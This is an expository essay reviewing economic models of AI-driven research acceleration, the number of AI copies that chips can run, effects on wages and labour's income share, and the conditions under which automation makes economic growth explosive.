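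What happens after full automation depends on how fast those means improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the condition r > 1 works as before. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In this model, a software-only explosion still requires r > 1, but that condition is no longer enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a milder version of this concern, that a growing population of AI researchers might start with the work that is easiest to divide, so that λ would fall as their number rose.

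Copies of an AI may be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and experimental records directly. Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But he thinks today's copies are too similar to each other. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

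Nobody has yet measured how much this limit matters. One could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and see how far each group gets in a fixed time. Without the fixed time, the test would mix up crowding with the growing difficulty of the problem. The limit applies only to adding more researchers. If each AI researcher becomes more intelligent or better at choosing experiments, progress can speed up without a larger team.

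### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next round of development. The approach resembles the way epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an infection will spread, and it gives Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction a precise form:

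R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that effect that remains after testing, approval and installation in the next system, and σ is how much harder research gets as AI improves. Suppose a gain could raise research productivity by 10%, 60% of that effect remains, and the harder problems left to solve lower productivity by 5%. R is then 0.6 × 10 / 5 = 1.2. When R is above 1, as it is here, the gain grows from one round to the next, and when R is below 1, the gain shrinks toward zero.

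Jones's equation with AI workers is a special case of this model. If every gain survives and takes effect immediately, a equals λ, σ equals β, and R equals r. The advantage of the general model is that its parts can change over time. For example, human review can lower χ if people can't check AI's results as fast as it produces them, even when the AI is very capable.

R does not depend on the overall pace of research, so rapid progress is not evidence that R is above 1. A company can improve its models quickly by spending more on people and chips while R stays below 1. R can also pass 1 without any visible change, because small gains take time to build up. Burtsev concludes that researchers have to measure how gains carry over from one round of development to the next, because a graph of benchmark scores can't show whether R is above 1.

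The delay between rounds limits the speed here too. An extra gain can multiply by at most R in each round, however much research takes place. If R is 1.5 and rounds are half a year apart, the gain takes at least ten months to double, which is far from a singularity even though R is well above 1.

In one version of Burtsev's model, self-amplification ends because research becomes steadily harder as AI nears the limits of a particular approach, and R eventually falls below 1 again. A new approach can then raise R, which would give several bursts of acceleration instead of a single explosion. Even a short burst can have a lasting effect. Burtsev simulates the time between a milestone for broadly competent AI and a later one for AI that performs much better on the same tasks. That time is 72 years without feedback and 53 years with feedback too weak to bring R to 1. It drops to 12 years when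 R rises modestly above 1 and falls back before the first milestone, and to less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries. He chose these feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of outcome, and no direct measurement yet supports any of them.

The model's most distinctive result is that several companies can together sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. For example, each gain at one of two laboratories might produce 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at the other, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but the pair has a joint reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

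### More researchers or better ones

These models are most useful for ruling out simple arguments, both Good's argument that an intelligence explosion is certain and the opposite argument that one is impossible because ideas get harder to find. Their predictions depend on guesses about a few numbers, and are very sensitive to those guesses near the threshold for an explosion.

Better measurements of r would be of limited help in predicting a singularity. The standard equation assumes that λ and β never change, so a value of r measured today determines all later growth. Ord argues that without this assumption, no measurement over a limited period can prove or exclude a singularity, because the outcome depends on how returns behave at every higher level of AI capability. For example, if AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued indefinitely,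 it would never produce a singularity, though many readers of the economic literature would see one coming.

There are good reasons to expect the numbers to change. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI accelerates only some parts of model development. If half of a model's computation goes through code that already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double the speed of that half, and further gains must come from elsewhere. They expect larger gains in work where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, than in designing new model structures, where testing takes many. The standard equation also has no separate term for experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well research labour can replace it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but two versions of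 their model gave conflicting answers. In a note on the Cunningham paper, researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, say the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The most serious problem is that L = C × A includes the number of researchers but not their ability. Ord says that the standard model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly an explosion in the amount of labour, and that we still lack a model of an actual intelligence explosion. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Few people who have worked in research would accept the implication, pointed out by Tadepalli, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research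 than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, all of them needed. AI can improve in two ways. Its efficiency rises when the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already perform, and its capability rises when it can perform tasks that previously only people could. Neither is enough alone:

- **Efficiency without capability.** The work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law, however many AI workers do the rest.
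- **Capability without efficiency.** Suppose a company has 100 people and enough chips for the equivalent of 1,000 more. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no cheaper to run, the company still has at most 1,100 researchers' worth of labour, now spread over more tasks. A workforce of fixed size can't keep up with ideas that get harder.

Acceleration therefore needs two conditions to hold together:

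λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

A 1% rise in the level of technology raises the output of each chip by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The σ in this formula (a different quantity from Burtsev's) measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1. If AI can already do every task and η is 1, the formula reduces to λ > β, the condition from Jones's equation. In the new version, progress can also accelerate without research ever becoming fully automatic, as long as the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough.

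Ord regards the standard model as roughly a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. That is reasonable if AI can already do all of the research, but otherwise counting AI workers may overstate progress, as in the first of Tadepalli's two cases.

Dividing research into tasks only partly solves the problem of quality. Within each task, Tadepalli still treats an AI that does outstanding work as equivalent to one that does adequate work more cheaply. That may be close enough for optimising code, but it is much less convincing for choosing a research direction, where one good suggestion may be worth more than any number of adequate ones. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord warns that performance could level off on problems without such a check.

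## Models of copied AI workers and human wages

Once a company has a trained model, the number of AI workers it can run depends on its chips and on how much computation each worker uses. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a roughly fixed number of arithmetic operations. The count is therefore a simple division:

simultaneous copies = usable operations per second ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second)

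### How many copies a stock of chips can run

Suppose a company's chips can perform 10^21 operations a second at full speed, about as many as a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips that run language models spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume only 10% of that capacity, or 10^20 operations a second, is usable. If each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations and each copy produces 50 tokens a second, a copy needs 10^13 operations a second, and the company can run ten million copies.

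These round numbers are illustrative but realistic. Epoch AI used similar ones to estimate how much work OpenAI's GPT-5 could do in 2025, assuming that 5% to 30% of capacity was usable and that each token took 1 to 6 × 10^11 operations. Epoch puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, so a copy running at 50 tokens a second would be about six times as fast. Copies can also run all 168 hours of the week, so ten million of them would work as many hours as 42 million people working 40 hours each.

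Estimates of how many human workers OpenAI's models could match depend far more on the method than on the exact number of chips. Epoch AI put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and compared it with human labour in two ways. A person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, and on that basis the output equals only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Dividing OpenAI's computation by an estimate of the human brain's computing power gives about 100,000 workers.

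The formula also simplifies what chips do. A copy has to process the text it reads as well as the text it writes, and agents (AI systems that work through long tasks with the help of tools) read much more than they write. In a study of computing supply, Epoch AI assumed that an agent reads 25,000 or even 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Chips can also run short of memory, or of capacity to exchange data with one another, before they run short of arithmetic capacity. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by memory and communication as well as by operations per second. In the formula, these limits lower the usable share of operations.

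The number of copies can grow quickly because chips and algorithms both improve. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Most of the difference arose because newer chips are better suited to running agents. At that rate, ten million copies would become 46 million after a year, with the same model running at the same speed. If researchers also halved the operations needed per token, there would be 92 million. Both kinds of improvement also lower the price of AI work. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

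Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many agents all AI companies together could run, based on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits AI chip production. By their estimate, chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will be high enough for so many agents.

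### More copies or longer thinking

The company in the example produces 500 million tokens a second in total. It could run ten million copies at 50 tokens a second each, or fewer than one million at 500, because chips work less efficiently when each copy has to respond quickly. The number of copies therefore means little unless their speed is also given. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt of power while keeping each agent at or above a set speed.

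The company can also choose how long each copy thinks about a task. If a task takes 100,000 tokens, the company can finish 18 million tasks an hour, or 1.8 million if each copy thinks ten times as long. Many short attempts work better when the work divides into separate pieces, or when a computer can check the results and keep the best one. Longer thinking works better when each step of a problem depends on the one before.

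### Why ten million copies are not ten million researchers

Copies of one model tend to share mistakes as well as knowledge. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of solving a problem. If ten such researchers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If ten copies always succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%. For real copies, the chance is somewhere in between, since their outputs vary and a company can give them different instructions.

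Trammell expects this weakness to shrink, because developers can retrain neural networks much more easily than people can change how they think. A team of AI models could eventually be more varied than a human team of the same size. Even then, crowding and the need to coordinate would make each additional researcher less useful than the last.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. The agents ran for about 20,000 hours in total, roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. The search shows what many copies can do, but also how hard it is to judge their contribution. Searching a database is close to the best case for copying, because each agent can take a different part of it.

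Whether the finding was new is disputed. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. The case is good evidence that hundreds of copies can divide up a large search, but weak evidence that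 they can replace hundreds of researchers, because choosing where to search may have mattered more than the search itself. Repeating the run with the same instructions but 95 agents instead of 950 would help show how much the extra agents added.

### How the cost of a copy caps a wage

An employer who can buy the same work from an AI worker has no reason to pay a person more than the AI worker costs. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, a copy producing 50 tokens a second costs $1.80 an hour. If the copy needs 500,000 tokens to fix a fault that takes a programmer an hour, it takes 2.8 hours and costs $5. Epoch AI puts the programmer's pay for that hour at $50 to $100.

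The cap is higher than $5 if the AI makes mistakes. If checking each attempt costs $10, 80% of attempts succeed, and the employer tries again after each failure, the average cost of a working fix is ($5 + $10) ÷ 0.8, or $18.75. That is the most the employer would pay a person for the same fix. Halving the price of tokens would lower the cap only to about $15.60, because most of the cost is checking. These figures hold only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If all copies fail on the same 20% of faults, the employer still needs a programmer for those, and the cost of AI doesn't limit what that programmer can charge.

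The cap applies to a single task, but most jobs consist of many tasks. If a programmer also decides what the software should do, cheaper repairs may make those decisions more valuable. Cheap AI workers therefore push wages down for the tasks they take over and can push them up for the tasks they leave to people. Economists have built several models to work out which effect is stronger.

### Hanson's model of falling computer prices

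*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) adds computers to a standard growth model. Output depends on labour, computers that help people work, and all other capital, including education. Labour can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. The human population and general technology grow at fixed rates, and the price of computers falls at a fixed rate. Companies can immediately build as many machine workers as they can afford.

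While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise in step with output per person. Once a machine worker earns enough to repay its cost, investors build more until a machine worker earns them the same as any other computer. Human wages then have to match what machine workers earn, which falls with the price of computers. If computer prices halve every two years, so do wages. Wages can fall below what a person needs to live on if a machine worker costs less than that to run.

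Growth speeds up at the same time. With the growth rates of technology and population at 1% and 1.5%, and computer prices falling at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year (which halves them every two years), Hanson's equation gives

before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.48 = 4.3% a year

after: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 = 45% a year

Before the change, labour has a weight of 0.25 in production and computers only 0.02. Afterwards computers take over labour's weight, so their falling price matters much more and population growth stops mattering. The divisor is 1 minus the combined weights of all the inputs that the economy can produce for itself. The number of machine workers would double about every ten months, faster than output, so each would earn less and less.

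Hanson meant these numbers to be conservative. When he let technology improve with production experience, lowering labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. To argue that such growth was not absurd, he cited his own extrapolation from economic history, which predicted that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. World output is growing much more slowly than that, which counts against the extrapolation but does not test the model, because AI cannot yet replace people in most jobs. The model's weakest assumption is that companies can build machine workers instantly, which removes the delay that matters most in the next model.

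### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by the amount of computation a machine needs to do each one. People can do every task. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and that limit rises exponentially. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task that people can.

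An example shows what happens to wages. Suppose that people can do one unit of work and machines nine, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 (0 would mean that one task cannot replace another at all). The paper's equations then give these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 98% |
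| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Automation raises wages at first, because people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't yet do, and each hour of their work supports more output. Later, people who have lost their old tasks crowd into a shrinking number of others. When machines can do 90% of tasks, labour is no longer scarce. Adding a person then raises output no more than adding a machine that can do the same amount of work, so both earn the same.

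The threshold is 90% in this example because machines supply nine tenths of all the work the economy can do, and more machines would raise it. With 99 units of machine work instead of nine, a worker would earn about 30 instead of 1 at 90% automation. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which makes people easier to replace, and capital accumulation, which makes the work left to them more valuable. If machines can do all tasks, the wage is 1 no matter how many machines there are.

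The long-run outcome depends on how many very difficult tasks there are. If difficulty has no upper limit and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. If too few remain, wages eventually collapse. If no human task is harder than some maximum, automation reaches all of them at a definite date and wages collapse then, however much people save. Korinek and Suh argue for such a maximum on the ground that the human brain has finite computing power. They simulate four cases:

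- **Business as usual.** Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. Output and wages both grow about as fast as they have in rich countries over the past century.
- **Full automation within 20 years.** Growth is far faster than in business as usual, but wages collapse as automation nears completion.
- **Full automation within five years.** Output grows about ten times as fast as in business as usual, and wages collapse sooner.
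- **A burst of automation, then a long tail of harder tasks.** Wages collapse after the burst and recover once investors have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

The fourth case shows why a few years of wage data can mislead. Wages could fall without people having become permanently replaceable. Rising wages would not show that workers were safe either, because wages in the table rise until machines can do more than two thirds of all tasks.

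### Restrepo's limit on labour income

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies the economy long after AGI arrives. Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on an Anthropic advisory council since May 2025, assumes that every kind of work can be done with a finite, though possibly very large, amount of computation, and that total computing power keeps growing without limit.

He then distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, without which it can. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. Companies eventually automate all the bottlenecks, because a fixed supply of human work would otherwise hold back everything else. They may leave some supplementary work to people. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

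output = A × (total computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

where A is the output that one more unit of computing power adds. A worker whom it would take c units of computing power to replace earns A × c. Before AGI, more computers make each worker more productive, since people and computers need each other. Afterwards their contributions simply add up. Doubling the number of computers no longer changes what a worker adds, so wages stop growing while output continues to rise.

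Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the economy's computing power at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower figure, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second, so labour's share could not fall below 1% until computing power had grown about eight million times. That would take 17 years at the growth rate in Li's estimate, 2.6-fold a year. Replacing a person might take much less computation than a brain performs. If it took 10^14 operations a second, the raw capacity behind each copy in the earlier example, reaching 1% would take 12 years. Nobody knows whether computing power can keep growing that fast. Even after AI can do every job, how far labour's share falls depends on how computing power compares with that of the whole human workforce.

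Restrepo raises only as an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Fortune (2026) reported his paper more strongly, as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Even if much work is never automated, that would be little comfort to workers. In Restrepo's model, companies leave supplementary work to people because the large supply of workers keeps wages below the cost of the computation that would replace them.

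Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before AGI, while Korinek and Suh describe a collapse. These results are closer than they sound, because the final wage in the table is less than a quarter of its peak but no lower than before automation began. In Hanson's model, wages keep falling. His result differs from Restrepo's because the two models differ on the value of one more computer. In Restrepo's model, that value settles at a constant because growth requires only computing power, which also stands for energy and machinery where needed. In Hanson's, computers become ever cheaper to make and each one adds less, so the worker it could replace also earns less. Restrepo's wage therefore holds steady only if everything that computers need grows as fast as they do.

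Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. The essay *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* considers an economy that could run without people but in which people and machines still make each other slightly more productive. For example, output might be K + √(K × L), where K is capital and L is labour. With one unit of labour and 100 units of capital, the wage is 5 and labour gets 4.5% of income. With 10,000 units of capital, labour's share falls to 0.5%, but the wage rises to 50. The effect on workers depends on whether a person can still add something that another copy could not.

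### The reply from comparative advantage

Two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The better country does best to concentrate on the goods where its lead is largest and buy the others. By the same reasoning, people could keep some jobs even if AI outperformed them at every job, because computation spent on one job is not available for another. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin relate this to the common comparison of people with ants, since even ants might have something worth trading for.

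The argument is correct about employment, but the wage could still be low. Suppose a clerk processes ten forms an hour and a copy processes a hundred, and an hour of the copy's computation could earn $40 in medical research. Replacing an hour of the clerk's work takes six minutes of the copy's time, which gives up $4 of research. A company would therefore hire the clerk only for less than $4 an hour. As the company adds chips, it runs out of research worth $40 an hour. When the best remaining use of the computation is worth $10 an hour, the company would hire the clerk only for less than $1 an hour.

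So scarce computation protects wages, but manufacturers are working to end the scarcity. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Korinek and Suh expect computation to earn very high returns at first and ordinary returns after a period of adjustment, which may be long.

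Restrepo adds that the textbook conclusion, in which each side specialises, doesn't hold when one side is much larger. If AI did only some of the essential work and people did the rest, the supply of AI work would grow while that of human work stayed fixed. The economy would soon need more of the work people were doing, and companies would use computation for that too. AI, as the larger side, would end up doing both kinds of work, and its costs would set the price of both.

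Scarce land and energy are a more serious problem for the argument, because people need them both to work and to live. The clerk in the example uses an office, electricity and a computer. If data centres bid up the cost of these to $5 an hour, the company would lose money even if the clerk worked for free, since the clerk saves it only $4. A wage of $4 also might not buy enough food if farmland can earn more as a site for power generation. Trade theory shows that both sides gain by trading, but it doesn't guarantee that what one side has to sell is worth enough to live on. In Korinek and Suh's model, scarce minerals or other fixed resources can halt growth while wages collapse.

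This pressure may take longer to reach physical work. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that software can be copied but robots have to be built. Until factories can make robots in large numbers, the cost of a robot will set a higher limit on a builder's wage than the cost of an AI copy sets on a programmer's.

### Work that people want from people

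Some customers may pay for a service because a person provides it. Hanson considers the status of having a human servant, and finds that such demand completely changes his result if it grows as fast as the economy. If services that only people can provide keep a weight of 0.05 in production, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with output. By his formula, wages would first drop by four fifths, as labour's weight fell from 0.25 to 0.05, and then double about every 28 months, returning to their old level in five to six years.

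Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even if machines were able to do everything. Society could also deliberately slow automation. In their model, this can bring workers large gains, but the economy loses a growing fraction of its output.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would last. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, knows the patient perfectly and draws on the skill of the best human therapists, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. In his model, the "human touch" only means that replacing the human takes more computation. That is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a judge, whose authority may depend on being human, or for a chess tournament, where the audience comes to watch people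 compete. If no amount of computation can provide what customers want, Restrepo's first assumption fails for that kind of work. Nobody knows how much of their income people would spend on such work, but the amount matters a great deal, since in Hanson's example a weight of 5% is enough to turn falling wages into rising ones.

### Who owns the copies

If wages become a small part of income, a person's standard of living depends mainly on what they own. At Hanson's growth rates, a family with $50,000 a year in wages and no capital would earn only about $6,000 a year six years after machine workers arrived. A family that started with $5,000 a year from investments, and reinvested enough to keep its share of the world's capital, would by then receive about $75,000 a year from them.

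Korinek and Suh's baseline model has a single representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work. When wages collapse, this household receives its income from capital instead, so the model can show that total income rises, but not whether most people would get any of the increase. In another version with workers of different skills, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns ever more while automation makes most people's labour far less valuable.

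Restrepo concludes that most income would go to the owners of computing power. Today these are mainly technology companies and their shareholders, though they won't necessarily keep all the gains from copying. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power they project served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If AI companies' revenues kept growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either demand will grow much faster than it has so far, or a glut of agents will push prices down. Lower prices would pass some of the gains on to customers and lower the cap on the wages of everyone whose work the agents can do.

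## Models of growth in the whole economy

AI research is a small industry, and it could speed up enormously while output elsewhere grew as before. Faster research leads to faster economic growth only if machines take over enough of the work in other industries, or if better AI improves the technology those industries use. Economists disagree about how much automation is enough. In one model, growth starts to accelerate by itself once AI does 13% of all tasks. In another calculation, unlimited machine work on half of the economy's inputs produces a one-time 19% increase in output. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how easily abundant work of one kind can replace scarce work of another.

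### Automation and steady growth

Most of this work builds on a model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which Aghion, Jones and Jones first circulated in 2017. One of them is the Charles Jones of the research equation. They treat AI as the latest form of automation, which has been under way since the spinning jenny and the steam engine, so past growth can help constrain guesses about future growth.

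They start with a simpler model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which machines do a share p of all tasks and people do the rest. Output per person then grows in the long run at

growth rate = g / (1 − p)

where g is the growth rate of technology. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output buys more machines, and the machines raise output again. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of tasks, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do nine tenths.

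Machines have taken over one task after another since the Industrial Revolution, but American growth has stayed near 2% instead of rising as Zeira's model predicts. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which means that people spend a fixed share of their income on each task's output, however cheap it gets. In actual economies, farming and manufacturing became far more productive and their prices fell, but people bought only somewhat more, so both sectors shrank as a share of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Growth then depends more on essential tasks that are hard to improve than on the tasks an economy already does well.

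Aghion and colleagues therefore set the elasticity below 1. Automation then raises machines' share of income by giving them more tasks, but lowers it by making those tasks cheaper. In a simulation where machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at about 2% a year, and machines end up doing nearly every task while earning only about a third of all income. People concentrate on a shrinking set of tasks that the economy can't do without.

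So almost complete automation is compatible with ordinary growth, but this result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. When technology in general also improves by 2% a year, and automation proceeds at the pace that keeps the machines' income share constant, growth speeds up throughout the 150-year simulation. A third version, which alternates 30 years of automation with 30 years of none, produces periods of slow growth and high capital income that look a little like recent American history. The authors acknowledge that adjusting the inputs can produce a wide range of outcomes.

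Automating research works in a similar way. If machines take over some research tasks and then take over no more, researchers get a one-time boost, and growth later returns to its old rate. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth stays higher. For example, suppose the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, ideas get harder to find at the rate β = 2, and there is no crowding. Technology then grows by 0.5% a year. If automation adds 2% a year to what each researcher gets done, technology grows by 1.5% a year. This speed-up would be large and lasting, but growth would not keep accelerating on its own.

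### When growth explodes

If machines can do all the work in production, output equals technology times capital, and every improvement in technology raises the growth rate of capital. Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output and each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Capital then grows by 10% a year before wear and tear, and by 20% once technology has doubled. The growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any date, so there is no singularity.

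Full automation of research is more powerful. In the notation of Jones's equation, technology then follows

dA/dt = K × A^(1 − β)

where K is the stock of machines, which grows with output. This ends in a singularity if β is below 1. That is the same threshold as the one for AI workers on a fixed stock of chips, λ > β, in the case where researchers don't crowd one another and λ = 1. The route is different, though. There, better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers. Here, a richer economy buys more machines, and it can do so even if no algorithm improves.

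Growth can also explode when machines do only part of the work, provided that the elasticity is 1, as in Zeira's model. Let p be the share of production tasks that machines do and q the share of research tasks. If a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% at given inputs, the condition for a singularity is

q > β × (1 − p)

With p at one third, roughly capital's share of income today, and β = 0.5, machines need to do more than a third of research. With β = 1 they need to do more than two thirds. At β = 2.4, a value that one estimate uses for the economy as a whole, even fully automated research is not enough unless machines also do about 58% of production. The threshold is therefore low only if ideas get harder to find slowly. (Trammell found a mistake in the last step of the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the result stands.)

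If the elasticity is below 1, partial automation can't do this, because the tasks left to people hold back everything else until machines can do those too.

### Research sectors that help one another

Tom Davidson of Forethought and three economists extended this model to an economy with separate research sectors for software, chips and other technology (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*). Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For instance, better algorithms make AI workers more useful to chip designers, and better chips can run more AI workers to look for better algorithms.

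As with the two laboratories in Burtsev's model, links like these can sustain accelerating growth even if no sector could do so alone. Suppose that, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, a 1% gain in chip technology eventually leads to a 2% gain in software, and a 1% gain in software leads to a 0.6% gain in chip technology. A 1% gain in chip technology then leads, through software, to a further 1.2% gain in chip technology, which leads to a still larger one. Cunningham and colleagues explain that, with more sectors, one can put all the links into a table, with each entry giving the effect of one input on the growth of another. Growth accelerates by itself if a number calculated from this table, its dominant eigenvalue, is above 1.

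The second loop runs through the economy, where extra output pays for more chips, and so for more AI workers and better models. Without AI, reinvestment soon runs into diminishing returns, because each additional machine has fewer people to work with. AI workers weaken that limit, since reinvestment can add labour as well as machinery. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives the condition for an explosion: each dollar spent on running AI must eventually bring back more than a dollar of output.

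Whether the economy meets this condition depends on three things: labour's current share of income, how quickly research runs into diminishing returns in each technology sector, and what share of tasks AI does in each sector. Using estimates of the first two from past data, Davidson and colleagues reach several results:

- If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive at 13%.
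- At 8%, the long-run growth rate has only doubled. Most of the effect of automation comes just before the threshold, so moderate growth would be a poor guide to how close the economy was.
- Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in the production of goods, because returns to chip research have historically diminished much more slowly than in other sectors.

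Their best-known result comes from a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, simulated output reaches a singularity within six years.

### What the six-year result depends on

The simulation starts from the very strong assumption that AI can already do all software research, including choosing what to work on, which the models of research treat as the hardest step. The six years begin at that point, so the result gives no calendar date. The simulation also assumes that past returns to research will hold at a speed of progress nobody has observed.

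The elasticity matters even more. Davidson and colleagues follow Zeira in setting it at 1, and they acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks. If AI does 13% of tasks and the amount of work done on them rises a thousandfold, with everything else unchanged, output rises about 2.5-fold at an elasticity of 1 but only 15% at 0.5. A second thousandfold increase raises output another 2.5-fold at an elasticity of 1, but adds almost nothing at 0.5 because the other 87% of tasks now limit output. An economic loop that runs on ever more AI workers would therefore stall at an elasticity of 0.5.

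The paper responds that automation need not stop at 13% or at 5%. If AI takes over new tasks fast enough, it removes bottlenecks as they appear, and growth can still be explosive. That is correct, but this condition is more demanding than reaching 13%, which was an appealing threshold because the economy already seemed close to it. With bottlenecks, explosive growth depends on how quickly AI can take on tasks it can't do today, and the model assumes that pace rather than predicting it.

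Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to reach a singularity. Describing growth as "explosive" in the mathematical sense therefore doesn't specify whether a singularity is years or decades away.

### Slow tasks and the size of the gain

Charles Jones, one of the three economists behind the original model, has since focused mainly on bottlenecks, which he calls "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Nobody became 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will make growth accelerate, but he expects large gains only once machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that are now slow.

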